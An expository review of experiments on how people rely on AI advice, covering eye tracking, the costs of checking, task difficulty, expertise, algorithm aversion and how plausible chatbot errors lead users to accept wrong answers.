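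The reanalysis also compared each final answer with the AI's grid and with the squares the participant had filled in before seeing that grid. The final answer was at least as accurate as both in 93% of puzzles with the perfect AI, 73% with the nearly perfect AI and 68% with the poor AI. This is a strict standard. A participant who got her first four squares right counted as perfect on her own, so any later mistake made her final answer fall short.

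A participant who studied a correct grid and changed it because she thought she had found a mistake kept control of her decision, but her reasons were bad. Copying the AI's grids would have made her more accurate, at least on the hard view. But to know that she should copy them, she would have needed to know that she had the nearly perfect AI and not the poor one. The participants best able to work out which AI they had were those who checked its answers on the easy view.

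### Looking at the AI's answer

Cao and Huang tested whether eye tracking could reveal reliance while a person was still deciding. For each puzzle, they calculated the share of looking time the participant spent on the AI's grid, and correlated it with agreement and with the participant's ratings.

| Correlation with time spent looking at the AI's grid | Easy view | Hard view |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.19 | 0.19 |
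| Stated reliance | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Stated trust | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The correlations of looking time with agreement and stated reliance are weak, though the paper calls them strong. Looking time accounts for about 4% of the variation in agreement and between 9% and 14% of the variation in stated reliance. A system that used a user's gaze to predict whether she was about to follow its advice would often be wrong.

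Even these figures may be less certain than they appear. The analysis treated each puzzle as a separate observation, although every participant contributed about five puzzles to each correlation. People have their own habits of looking and of using rating scales, so five puzzles from one person provide less evidence than one puzzle from each of five people. With only 35 independent observations, a correlation would need to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, and only one of the six does. The effective number of observations is somewhere between 35 and the total number of puzzles. Cao and colleagues later tried to predict stated reliance from gaze and other information, but none of the predictors was significant.

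Cao and Huang conclude from the contrast between the last two rows that reliance and trust differ. They suggest that people rate reliance by how far the AI was involved in their answer, while trust has more to do with emotion and willingness to use the AI. The conclusion is probably right, but the eye-tracking data support it only weakly. Trust depended heavily on which AI people had, while looking time did not differ significantly between the three AIs, so any link between looking and trust would be hard to see in a correlation that combined all three groups. Correlations within each group would have been a fairer test.

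The ratings are better evidence. Participants with the perfect AI rated their trust at 6.19 but their reliance at only 4.68, perhaps because they could solve half of the puzzles without help.

A long look at the AI's answer is also hard to interpret, because a participant might be copying the grid, comparing it with her own or searching it for mistakes. Cao and Huang expected more looking to go with more reliance and trust. But according to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, automation researchers usually take frequent looking as a sign of less trust. Cao and colleagues concede that a user might look at a suggestion because she distrusts it and then choose the opposite.

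### Later studies of gaze

Physicians in a simulated intensive care unit looked more at the advice they were more likely to reject, so gaze would have been a misleading measure of their reliance. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 physicians to choose drug doses for patients with sepsis, before and after seeing recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the recommendations were dangerously high or low. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The researchers could track the eyes of 19 physicians, who fixed their gaze on the unsafe recommendations 37% more often than on the safe ones.

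*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same simulation, calculated the weight of advice for each physician's doses. It found no strong evidence that this was related to how often the physician looked at the AI's screen. With only 19 physicians, the study could easily have missed a correlation as small as those in the block puzzle.

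The meaning of a gaze pattern can also change with the quality of the advice. In *Eyes Can’t Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 54 people judge whether factual claims were true, with correct AI advice, incorrect advice or none. Participants looked at the evidence less when the advice was correct than when it was incorrect or absent. The researchers also trained programs to infer people's confidence and mental effort from their eye movements, and found that the best programs and the most useful signals differed between the three conditions. This is a practical problem for any system that monitors users' eyes, because outside an experiment nobody knows in advance whether the advice is correct.

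Sun and colleagues report that eye movements predicted with about 79% accuracy whether participants' decisions were right. But participants were right about 79% of the time, so a program that always predicted a right decision would have been about as accurate.

In their study, participants also judged some claims without any AI, a comparison that the block puzzle lacked. AI advice raised participants' average confidence from 5.22 out of 7 to 5.93 when it was correct and 5.79 when it was incorrect, but made no significant difference to their accuracy. If the same happened in the block puzzle, some of the confidence reported there may have come from having an AI at all. But the tasks were very different, and people were already right about 78% of the claims without help.

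How people check an AI's answer may be more informative than how long they look at it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*RelEYEance*, 2025) recorded the eye movements of people monitoring drones with the help of AI alarms. Gaze patterns related to checking the alarms distinguished appropriate reliance from overreliance and underreliance, and a second study found that the method could detect overreliance and underreliance as people worked. In a small study for a master's thesis, Rejc (*Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, 2026) gave 18 people instructions from a chatbot that made mistakes. Those who trusted the chatbot more checked less with their eyes and followed more of its wrong instructions. This conflicts with the near-zero correlation between looking and trust in Cao and Huang's block puzzle, although they measured looking at the AI's answer itself, while Rejc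 measured checking.

However, checking does not guarantee a good decision. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors to look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with an AI that was wrong in a quarter of cases. Participants looked back and forth between the AI's answer and the X-ray more often when the AI was wrong. When it was wrong, those without any explanation did this about six times per X-ray but rejected only 51% of the wrong answers. Those who could open a card telling them which part of the X-ray to check did it eight to nine times and rejected 57%. Han and colleagues do not count the difference in rejection rates as evidence of better diagnosis. They add that looking back and forth may reflect uncertainty or a difficult image as well as checking.

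## What a harder task does to reliance and control

The doctors and medical students who checked an AI's answers against chest X-rays still accepted many of the wrong ones. Checking helps only if the person can recognise a mistake, which is less likely when the task is hard.

A harder task affects reliance in three ways. People become less sure they could do it themselves, so the AI looks better by comparison. Checking the AI's answer takes more time and effort. A check is also more likely to miss mistakes. All of this can happen without a change in how much people trust the AI.

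### When a check is worth the effort

Suppose the designer asks the chatbot how many days the client has to pay under a contract, and whether the clause on intellectual property would stop her from reusing her own templates. She can check the answer about payment by finding the number in the contract, but to check the one about templates she would have to read up on copyright law, and she might still miss a mistake.

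A simple rule describes when she should check:

Chance that the AI is wrong × chance that a check catches the error × loss from the error > cost of checking

If she measures losses and costs in hours of work, the two questions might compare like this:

| | Days to pay | Reusing templates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chatbot is wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a check catches the error | 0.95 | 0.3 |
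| Loss from the error | 10 | 10 |
| Expected gain from checking | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Cost of checking | 0.5 | 2 |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |

She trusts the chatbot equally on both questions, but it makes sense for her to check only the answer about payment. She can check that answer in half an hour and would almost certainly catch a mistake. Checking the other answer would take longer, and she would be less likely to catch a mistake. Either difference alone would be enough to put her off checking it.

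The answer about payment is worth checking if she thinks the chatbot is wrong more than about 5% of the time, while the answer about templates is worth checking only if she thinks it is wrong more than 67% of the time. Anyone whose estimate falls between the two should check the answer about payment and accept the one about templates, so asking people how much they trust the chatbot would reveal little about which answers they check.

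Checking can also lead her to reject a right answer. Suppose she would also lose 10 hours by doing that, and that checking a correct answer about templates has a 5% chance of making her reject it. The expected loss is 0.45 hours (0.9 × 0.05 × 10), which is more than the 0.3 hours she could expect to gain, so she would be better off not checking even if it took no time.

If she accepts the answer about templates without checking it, she has good reasons for not checking but no reasons of her own to believe the answer, so she has little control over what she concludes.

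### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh costs and benefits in roughly this way, and that overreliance is therefore a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. They tested this with mazes that each had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which was the true one. It was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone, who got 83.5% right in pilot tests. Easy mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50.

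In the main experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggested exit. The other half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. People who saw only the exit accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. They could check an answer only by solving the maze themselves, which takes longer when the maze is bigger. The highlighted route made no detectable difference on easy or medium mazes, but on hard mazes it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Following a line to see whether it hits a wall is much less work than solving a 50-by-50 maze, but it saves almost no work on a 10-by-10 maze.

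In further experiments, people accepted more wrong answers when the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which takes more effort to follow, than when it highlighted the route. The list was no better than having no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it went through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, 114 participants accepted fewer wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

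These results fit the rule well, although the researchers recorded only which answers people accepted, not whether they checked them. Differences in trust are unlikely to explain the results, because Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust constant by not telling participants how accurate the AI was and giving no feedback during the main task.

The rule may also explain why AI explanations did not reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. For example, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal might be given the AI's estimate for each ingredient as an explanation. Checking those estimates is about as much work as estimating the calories from scratch, so the explanation saves her no work.

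Mazes are unusually easy to check, however, because a mistake shows up as a line through a wall, while a misreading of a contract leaves no such visible mark. The blue route is even harder to reproduce in other tasks, since a program that could colour in its own mistakes could usually correct them instead.

### Leaning on advice when unsure

People also take more advice when a task makes them less sure of themselves. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three experiments in which about 1,500 people estimated the size of crowds in photographs, from 15 people to 5,000. Each easy photograph was an enlarged corner of a hard one. After a first estimate, participants saw a suggested figure and could revise their answer. A label attributed the figure either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other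 people. In two of the experiments the figure was always correct, so only the label differed.

In the first experiment, participants were about 0.6 points less confident about hard photographs than about easy ones, on a four-point scale. For hard photographs, they gave about 0.13 more weight to the crowd's figure and about 0.17 more to the algorithm's. Bogert and colleagues emphasise the extra 0.04 for the algorithm, which they found in all three experiments, but it is small compared with the 0.13, so difficulty mostly made people rely more on advice of any kind.

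In the third experiment, half of the suggested figures were double the correct number. Participants gave these less weight than correct figures, by 0.11 if the advice came from the crowd and slightly more if it came from the algorithm. This caution seems to have weakened or disappeared when the photographs were hard. Bogert and colleagues do not state the direction of this result, but the way they coded their data implies that the difference in weight between correct and doubled figures shrank by about 0.15 on hard photographs. Few people could tell that 4,000 is too high for a photograph of 2,000 people, though they can see that 30 is too high for one of 15.

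The evidence on whether harder tasks increase reliance on AI is mixed. Bogert and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which difficulty made no difference to people's preference for algorithms, or even reduced their reliance on them, and Cao and Huang found no overall rise in agreement with the AI on their harder puzzle. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), however, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues cite several studies that link harder tasks to stronger overreliance, including one by Salimzadeh and colleagues (2024).

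Some of this disagreement may come from counting how often people follow advice without checking whether they can judge it. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction clearer. Participants judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. In training, students got about 94% of the easy displays right but only 53% of the hard ones, barely better than guessing. They could then ask an algorithm for help if they waited one second, and they knew it was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard displays.

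In an experiment, 162 students asked an algorithm for help on about 8% of easy displays and 30% to 40% of hard ones. They often overruled its wrong answers on easy displays, but on hard displays they followed its answers at least 83% of the time on average, whether right or wrong. Following it was reasonable, since 70% accuracy is much better than 53%, but they could hardly tell its mistakes from its correct answers. They therefore had little control over the answer that followed, even though they chose when to ask for help.

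They would have got more hard displays right by asking every time. In a later experiment with 65 students, Liang and colleagues told some of them this. Those students asked for help on 56% of hard displays, compared with 47% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants said they wanted to compete with the algorithm, so they valued deciding alone even though it meant more wrong answers.

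### Switching automation on

In Patton's three experiments, people could choose whether to have automation at all, and difficulty had less effect. In the warehouse experiment, participants matched barcodes while dispatching trucks, and could switch on an alert that told them when a truck was full. When the barcodes used similar-looking letters, participants matched 81% of them correctly instead of 93%, and dispatched 57% of trucks on time instead of 63%. But they were about as confident that they could manage the trucks by hand, and no more likely to switch on the alert. They may not have realised that the harder barcodes were making them worse at dispatching trucks.

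Patton's second experiment made the automated task itself harder. Fifty people moved a ship around a screen and tried to work out which of the other ships was hunting or shadowing it. An optional aid highlighted suspicious ships. As the number of other ships rose from 5 to 20, participants' accuracy fell from 46% to 24%, yet their use of the aid did not differ significantly across the four levels of difficulty. Patton found a difference only when comparing the two extremes. Participants used the aid on 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% of trials with 20. This is only weak evidence that difficulty affected use of the aid, because Patton made the comparison after the overall test had found no significant difference. The aid also became less accurate as the number of ships rose, which gave people less reason to switch it on.

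The third experiment had 86 participants and used a wider range of difficulty. Participants who saw 15 ships belonged to two groups, so the table gives two averages for their ratings of confidence and trust.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Perceived difficulty (1 to 5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Self-confidence | 3.31 | 2.43 and 2.31 | 2.17 |
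| Trust in the aid | 3.20 | 3.21 and 3.34 | 3.49 |
| Use of the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Use of the aid rose sharply between 2 and 15 ships. Among people who rated both levels, trust hardly moved (3.20 and 3.21), while self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence would predict this pattern, and a researcher who measured only trust would have missed it. Between 15 and 28 ships, self-confidence and use both changed little.

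Patton also tried to find out whether people respond to how hard a task is or to how hard it feels. Some participants saw 2 ships before they saw 15, and others saw 28 first. This should have made 15 ships feel harder to the first group, but both groups rated 15 ships about equally difficult. Patton still concludes that perceived workload influences the use of automation, because both rose with the number of ships. But in a statistical model that also included the number of ships, self-confidence and trust, participants' ratings of workload and difficulty did not predict use, while the number of ships and self-confidence did.

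Earlier research on always-on automation has more consistently found that people rely on it more when tasks are harder. One likely reason is that people have to decide whether to switch on an optional aid before they see what it suggests. Someone who doesn't realise how badly she is doing won't switch it on, but she would see advice that was already on the screen. Switching an aid on also takes some effort, and Patton cites a study in which people tended to pick one level of automation and stay with it.

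Liang and colleagues' participants could also choose whether to ask for help, but they asked far more often on hard displays. They knew how accurate the algorithm was. In the ship experiments, by contrast, Patton told participants after each trial whether their own answer was right, but not whether the aid's was. The difference between 94% and 53% is also easy to notice.

People have more control over how they work when they can leave automation off, but they don't always use that control well. In Patton's second experiment, participants were right 47% of the time when they turned the aid on and 19% when they left it off. Since they chose for themselves, some of this gap may reflect who turned the aid on and when. But when Patton assigned the same participants to work with and without the aid, they were still right more often with it (43%) than without it (26%).

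### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People who face a hard question can also decline to answer it. Marcoccia and colleagues tested how often people do this when an AI is available. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and used a language model that nearly always got them wrong. In the two simplest experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. People who could choose to consult the AI declined 6% and 3% of the time.

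Three further experiments added money for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the experiment with 843 people, a reminder of these terms appeared with every question:

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% | 32% |
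| AI, money | 8% | 16% | 76% |

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that they would have got right alone. They were also more sure of themselves. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average without money rose from 30 out of 100 to 76 when people had access to the AI. (Shaw and Nave also found that people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident.)

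Participants would have broken even by answering "I don't know" to all six questions. Instead, on average, those without the AI lost about 3 cents and those with it lost about 36 cents.

Financial incentives reversed part of the harm. They also reduced how often participants asked for the AI's advice, from 5.3 of the six questions to 4.5. The researchers had predicted that incentives would increase "I don't know" answers less among people with the AI than among those without it, but they found no significant difference. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the results were similar. Making the advice optional had offered little protection because most people had asked for it anyway.

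Participants may have been sensibly delegating to a tool they thought was reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues reject this explanation because the advice was wrong, but participants did not know that. With these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks she is more than 50% likely to be right. Someone whose chatbot usually answers factual questions correctly could reasonably think so, and would then have no reason to say "I don't know". Her mistake would be to assume that the AI was as good at these questions as at others.

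The fall in accuracy depends on which questions and which AI the researchers chose. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, people who copied it would have got 90% right instead of about 28%. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. The experiments therefore do not show that AI makes people less accurate on hard questions in general. They also do not show that difficulty caused the results, because the researchers included no easy questions for comparison.

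The disappearance of "I don't know" is more likely to occur elsewhere, because it requires only a plausible answer that people cannot easily check, even if that answer is right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether it happens to the same degree with an AI that is usually right. If it does, people would gain on most questions but lose on the occasional one the AI gets wrong, where they might otherwise have admitted they didn't know.

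### What expertise changes

The same task can be hard for one person and easy for another. A copyright lawyer could check the chatbot's answer about templates in half an hour and would probably notice a mistake. Under the checking rule, she should check the answer and the designer should accept it, even if both think the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time. The people who most need the AI's help therefore often have the least reason to check it, while experts can keep control with less effort.

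Experts do not always use this advantage well. Liang and colleagues cite research in which experts rejected advice from both algorithms and people more often than laypeople did. They add that medical expertise often comes with overconfidence. Like the loan officer who overrated herself, an overconfident doctor may dismiss a correct suggestion.

People's actual skill can be a poor predictor of how much they rely on AI. In Patton's second experiment, people's performance without the aid had almost no correlation with how often they switched it on (0.007). In one of Bogert and colleagues' experiments, participants whose first estimates were more accurate relied on the algorithm about as much as everyone else. People can act only on how good they think they are, and in Patton's third experiment the correlation between self-confidence and unaided accuracy was only 0.34.

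General abilities may not make up for a lack of expertise in the task. Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers three tasks of increasing complexity, with either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts to help them. The chatbot reduced mental effort overall and saved time on the simpler tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex, and neither tool was consistently more accurate. People's self-rated skill with data made no reliable difference to these results. Similarly, Vasconcelos and colleagues expected that, on hard mazes, the highlighted route would make less difference to people who enjoy demanding thinking, but they found no evidence of this.

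Practice can help people recognise the limits of their skill, even if it doesn't make them better at the task. Liang and colleagues gave some students an extra round of training, with feedback, on hard displays of dots. These students were no better at judging the dots afterwards, but they asked for the algorithm's help on 40% of hard displays, compared with 30% among students who had trained only on easy ones. On easy displays, both groups asked equally rarely.

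## What the AI's accuracy and errors do to reliance and control

Some students in Liang and colleagues' study learned the limits of their own skill from feedback. To decide when to rely on an AI, people also have to learn how often it is right, but outside experiments they seldom find out the correct answers. They may have to judge the AI by the mistakes they happen to notice, or by how often its answers match their own.

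### How users learn an AI's accuracy

Feedback is the most dependable way to learn, but it is slow. Suppose the designer has used the chatbot for 30 contracts, and each time a lawyer has told her it was right. She can be fairly sure that the chatbot is wrong about fewer than 10% of contracts, because with a 10% error rate it would have only a 4% chance of getting all 30 right. But she can't rule out an error rate of 5%, which would produce a perfect record 21% of the time.

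Without the lawyer, she sees only the mistakes she can spot herself. If she spots three in ten of them, a chatbot that is wrong about 10% of contracts has a 40% chance of looking perfect to her over 30 contracts.

Where she can't spot mistakes at all, she still knows whether the chatbot agrees with her. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the AI is right with probability *a*, the user is right with probability *s*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

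Agreement = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*)

| | User is right 95% of the time | User is right 75% of the time | User is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right 95% of the time | 90.5% | 72.5% | 54.5% |
| AI is right 75% of the time | 72.5% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| AI is right 55% of the time | 54.5% | 52.5% | 50.5% |

An expert (the first column) agrees with an excellent AI far more often than with a poor one, and would notice the difference within about ten questions. A user who is barely better than guessing (the last column) agrees with both about half the time. Her rates of agreement with the two differ by four percentage points, and she would need around 600 questions to distinguish that gap from chance.

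The user could correct for her own mistakes if she knew how often she made them. But suppose she is right 75% of the time, thinks she is right 95% of the time, and agrees with the AI on 72.5% of questions. She will conclude that the AI is right 75% of the time, when it is actually right 95% of the time. This may partly explain why some participants in Cao and Huang's block puzzle, who got no feedback, overruled the nearly perfect AI on the hard view.

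Agreement misleads people even more when the AI makes the same mistakes as they do. A user who is right 60% of the time agrees with a perfect AI on 60% of questions, and with an AI that shares all her misconceptions on 100%. If she judges the two AIs by how often they agree with her, she will prefer the one that is wrong 40% of the time.

### When people see an algorithm fail

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduces its studies with the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She will probably shrug it off, but if her GPS had made the same mistake, she might hesitate to use it again. The five studies had 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants played an admissions officer who had to predict how well business students had done, using details from the students' real applications. They could bet on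 a statistical model's predictions or on a person's, usually their own.

In the first study, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions beside the true results. A second group made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. All participants then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction that came close.

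In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model outperformed people. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Some loss of confidence after an error is reasonable. Suppose someone has seen a model get 19 out of 20 answers right, and so expects it to be right 95% of the time. Another right answer raises her estimate only to 95.2% (20 out of 21), while a wrong one lowers it to 90.5% (19 out of 21). Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey similarly found that when people used an automated aid to identify faults, its failures affected their trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did. But losing some confidence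 in a model doesn't justify switching to a forecaster who has made worse mistakes.

Participants in the first study also had to use either the model's predictions or their own for all ten students, so they couldn't overrule an individual prediction that looked odd. Some may have objected to losing all say over the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) later reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

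By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings can both be true if people start with high expectations of algorithms and lower them after seeing mistakes.

Mistakes on easy tasks seem to reduce trust and reliance more than mistakes on difficult ones. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006 by giving people an automated aid for detecting targets. For some participants, the aid missed targets that were easy to see, and for others it missed only difficult ones. Participants who had seen it fail on easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult ones.

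Their suspicion may be misplaced, because what is hard for a machine may differ from what is hard for a person. A mistake that looks stupid to a user may therefore reveal little about how the machine does on questions she can't answer herself. The suspicion would make sense if the aid were a person, since an accountant who can't add up a column of figures is unlikely to be good at tax law.

### Good use of AIs of different quality

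In one experiment, people made good use of an AI even when it was less accurate than they were. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They had an AI's help with 192 of the photographs. The AI was less accurate than people for a third of the participants, about as accurate for another third, and more accurate for the rest. Its answer appeared beside the photograph from the start, with darker green marking the categories it rated as more likely. After choosing a category and stating their confidence, participants saw the correct answer.

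Participants did better with any of the three AIs than without one. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared the participants' results with a theoretical maximum, which counted a photograph as correct if either the AI or an unaided person got it right. Participants came close to this maximum, although reaching it would require always knowing which of the two was right.

Participants with the weakest AI were more accurate than it was, so they clearly weren't copying it. With the two better AIs, participants' accuracy was closer to the AI's, so overall accuracy is weaker evidence that they weren't copying. But when participants had low confidence in their answers, they still did much better than they would have by copying the AI.

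The researchers suggest three reasons. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure. Stating their confidence made them think about each answer. Feedback after every photograph taught them what the AI was good at. All three are plausible, but they applied to every participant, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

The AI's shading probably helped too, since it showed people when an answer was doubtful. The number of categories may also have helped. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time if there are only two possible answers, and about 99% of the time if there are 16 and mistakes are spread evenly among them, because they will rarely make the same mistake.

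Dietvorst and colleagues also gave participants feedback, but many still chose the worse forecaster. Those participants could not tell from an application whether a prediction was right, whereas someone told that a blurry shape is a bicycle can look for the wheels.

### A chatbot with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when a chatbot's mistakes are harder to see. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small online sample that repeated the first experiment. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

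Participants could ask a chatbot for help and were free to ignore its answers. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to a random selection of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Compared with working alone, these scores are 25 percentage points higher and 14 lower (the paper's abstract gives 15). People with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

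Participants with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of its answers were wrong. They do not seem to have noticed how unreliable it was.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides their own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a limited task, such as a calculation, but keeps control of the reasoning. Across the experiments, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they followed its answer in 73% of cases, which Shaw and Nave classified as surrender. In another 20%, people rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, which they classified as offloading. In the remaining 7%, people rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

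The 73% probably overstates how often people gave up their own judgement. Without any help, participants in the first experiment got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer as the chatbot. Someone who thinks "10 cents" and then reads "10 cents" may feel that the chatbot has confirmed her reasoning. If the people who consulted the chatbot would also have got 54% wrong alone, the chatbot caused only about a third of the wrong answers they accepted. The experiment did not record how carefully anyone read the chatbot's explanations.

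A chatbot's agreement can mislead users. The chatbot's mistakes were the ones people were most likely to make themselves, so when a user was wrong, it would often have agreed with her.

### Who resisted, and whether resisting helped

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the first experiment, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had more than three times the odds of doing so. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected the ratings. Across all the experiments, people were less likely to surrender if they scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking, although neither trait predicted following the chatbot in the second experiment.

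In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants resisted the chatbot's influence by using it once or never, and their accuracy did not depend on whether it was right. They trusted AI less than the frequent users did but were no more intelligent.

Keeping more control did not make these independent participants more accurate overall. Without a time limit, they got 51.5% of the puzzles right. Frequent users got 80.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of about 50%. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time and frequent users had used it in the same way, they would have averaged 74%. Even in the first experiment, people with the chatbot got about 51% right overall, slightly more than people without it.

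Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best thing to do. They worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. On this view, the frequent users' problem was that they relied on the chatbot almost as much when it was wrong as when it was right.

Rewards and immediate feedback reduced this problem in the third experiment. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and found out immediately whether they were right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, this raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers they rejected from 20% to 42%. They also followed more of its right answers (92%, up from 88%), so they had not just become suspicious of everything it wrote.

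Added together, as with Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, these two percentages come to 108 without bonuses and feedback and 135 with them. A total of 100 would mean that people could not tell right answers from wrong ones. But Shaw and Nave introduced the bonuses and feedback together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Participants still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, and they had few chances to learn how often it was wrong because it was available on only six puzzles.

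### Errors that users can and cannot see

These studies appear to conflict. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study abandoned a good model because it made mistakes, and participants in Cao and Huang's study remained fairly independent of a poor AI. But participants in Shaw and Nave's study followed four in five wrong answers from a chatbot that was wrong about half the time.

The most likely explanation is that people stay in control when using a poor AI only if they can see its errors. Participants could see the statistical model's errors because the researchers showed them the true results. In the block puzzle, the poor AI made many mistakes on a view that people could solve almost perfectly by themselves. But participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment got no feedback, and the chatbot's wrong answers looked sensible.

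The number of errors a user sees is the number the AI makes multiplied by her chance of noticing each one. Suppose one AI makes crude mistakes and another makes more mistakes but explains them well:

| | Crude mistakes | Well-explained mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Chance that the user notices each one | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong answers she notices | 8 | 3 |
| Wrong answers she accepts | 2 | 27 |
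| Accuracy as it appears to her | 92% | 97% |

She will trust the second AI more and check it less, even though it is wrong three times as often. She still makes the final decision with both, but she has little control over the 27 wrong answers because nothing prompts her to question them.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed accidents with industrial machines on inadequate feedback from automated systems, not on automation itself. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which Lee and See describe, may be an example.

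Chatbots' fluent writing can hide errors in a similar way, because they write as fluently when wrong as when right. They may also give reasons, which make a mistake more convincing to anyone who can't check those reasons. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked people questions about films, plausible wrong answers made them almost entirely stop admitting that they didn't know.

No experiment described here isolates the effect of fluency. Shaw and Nave showed that people accept wrong answers from a chatbot, but they did not measure how much its style contributes, because they did not compare its explanations with bare answers or badly written ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like features cause surrender.

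### Uneven reliability

Recent AI models make it harder for users to learn from the errors they do see. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 sets of four close variations, and each model answered every question six times.

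On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. For the five best models, the estimates averaged 86% of sets and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Requiring a model to be right 16 times lowers its score. If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The actual figure was much higher because mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

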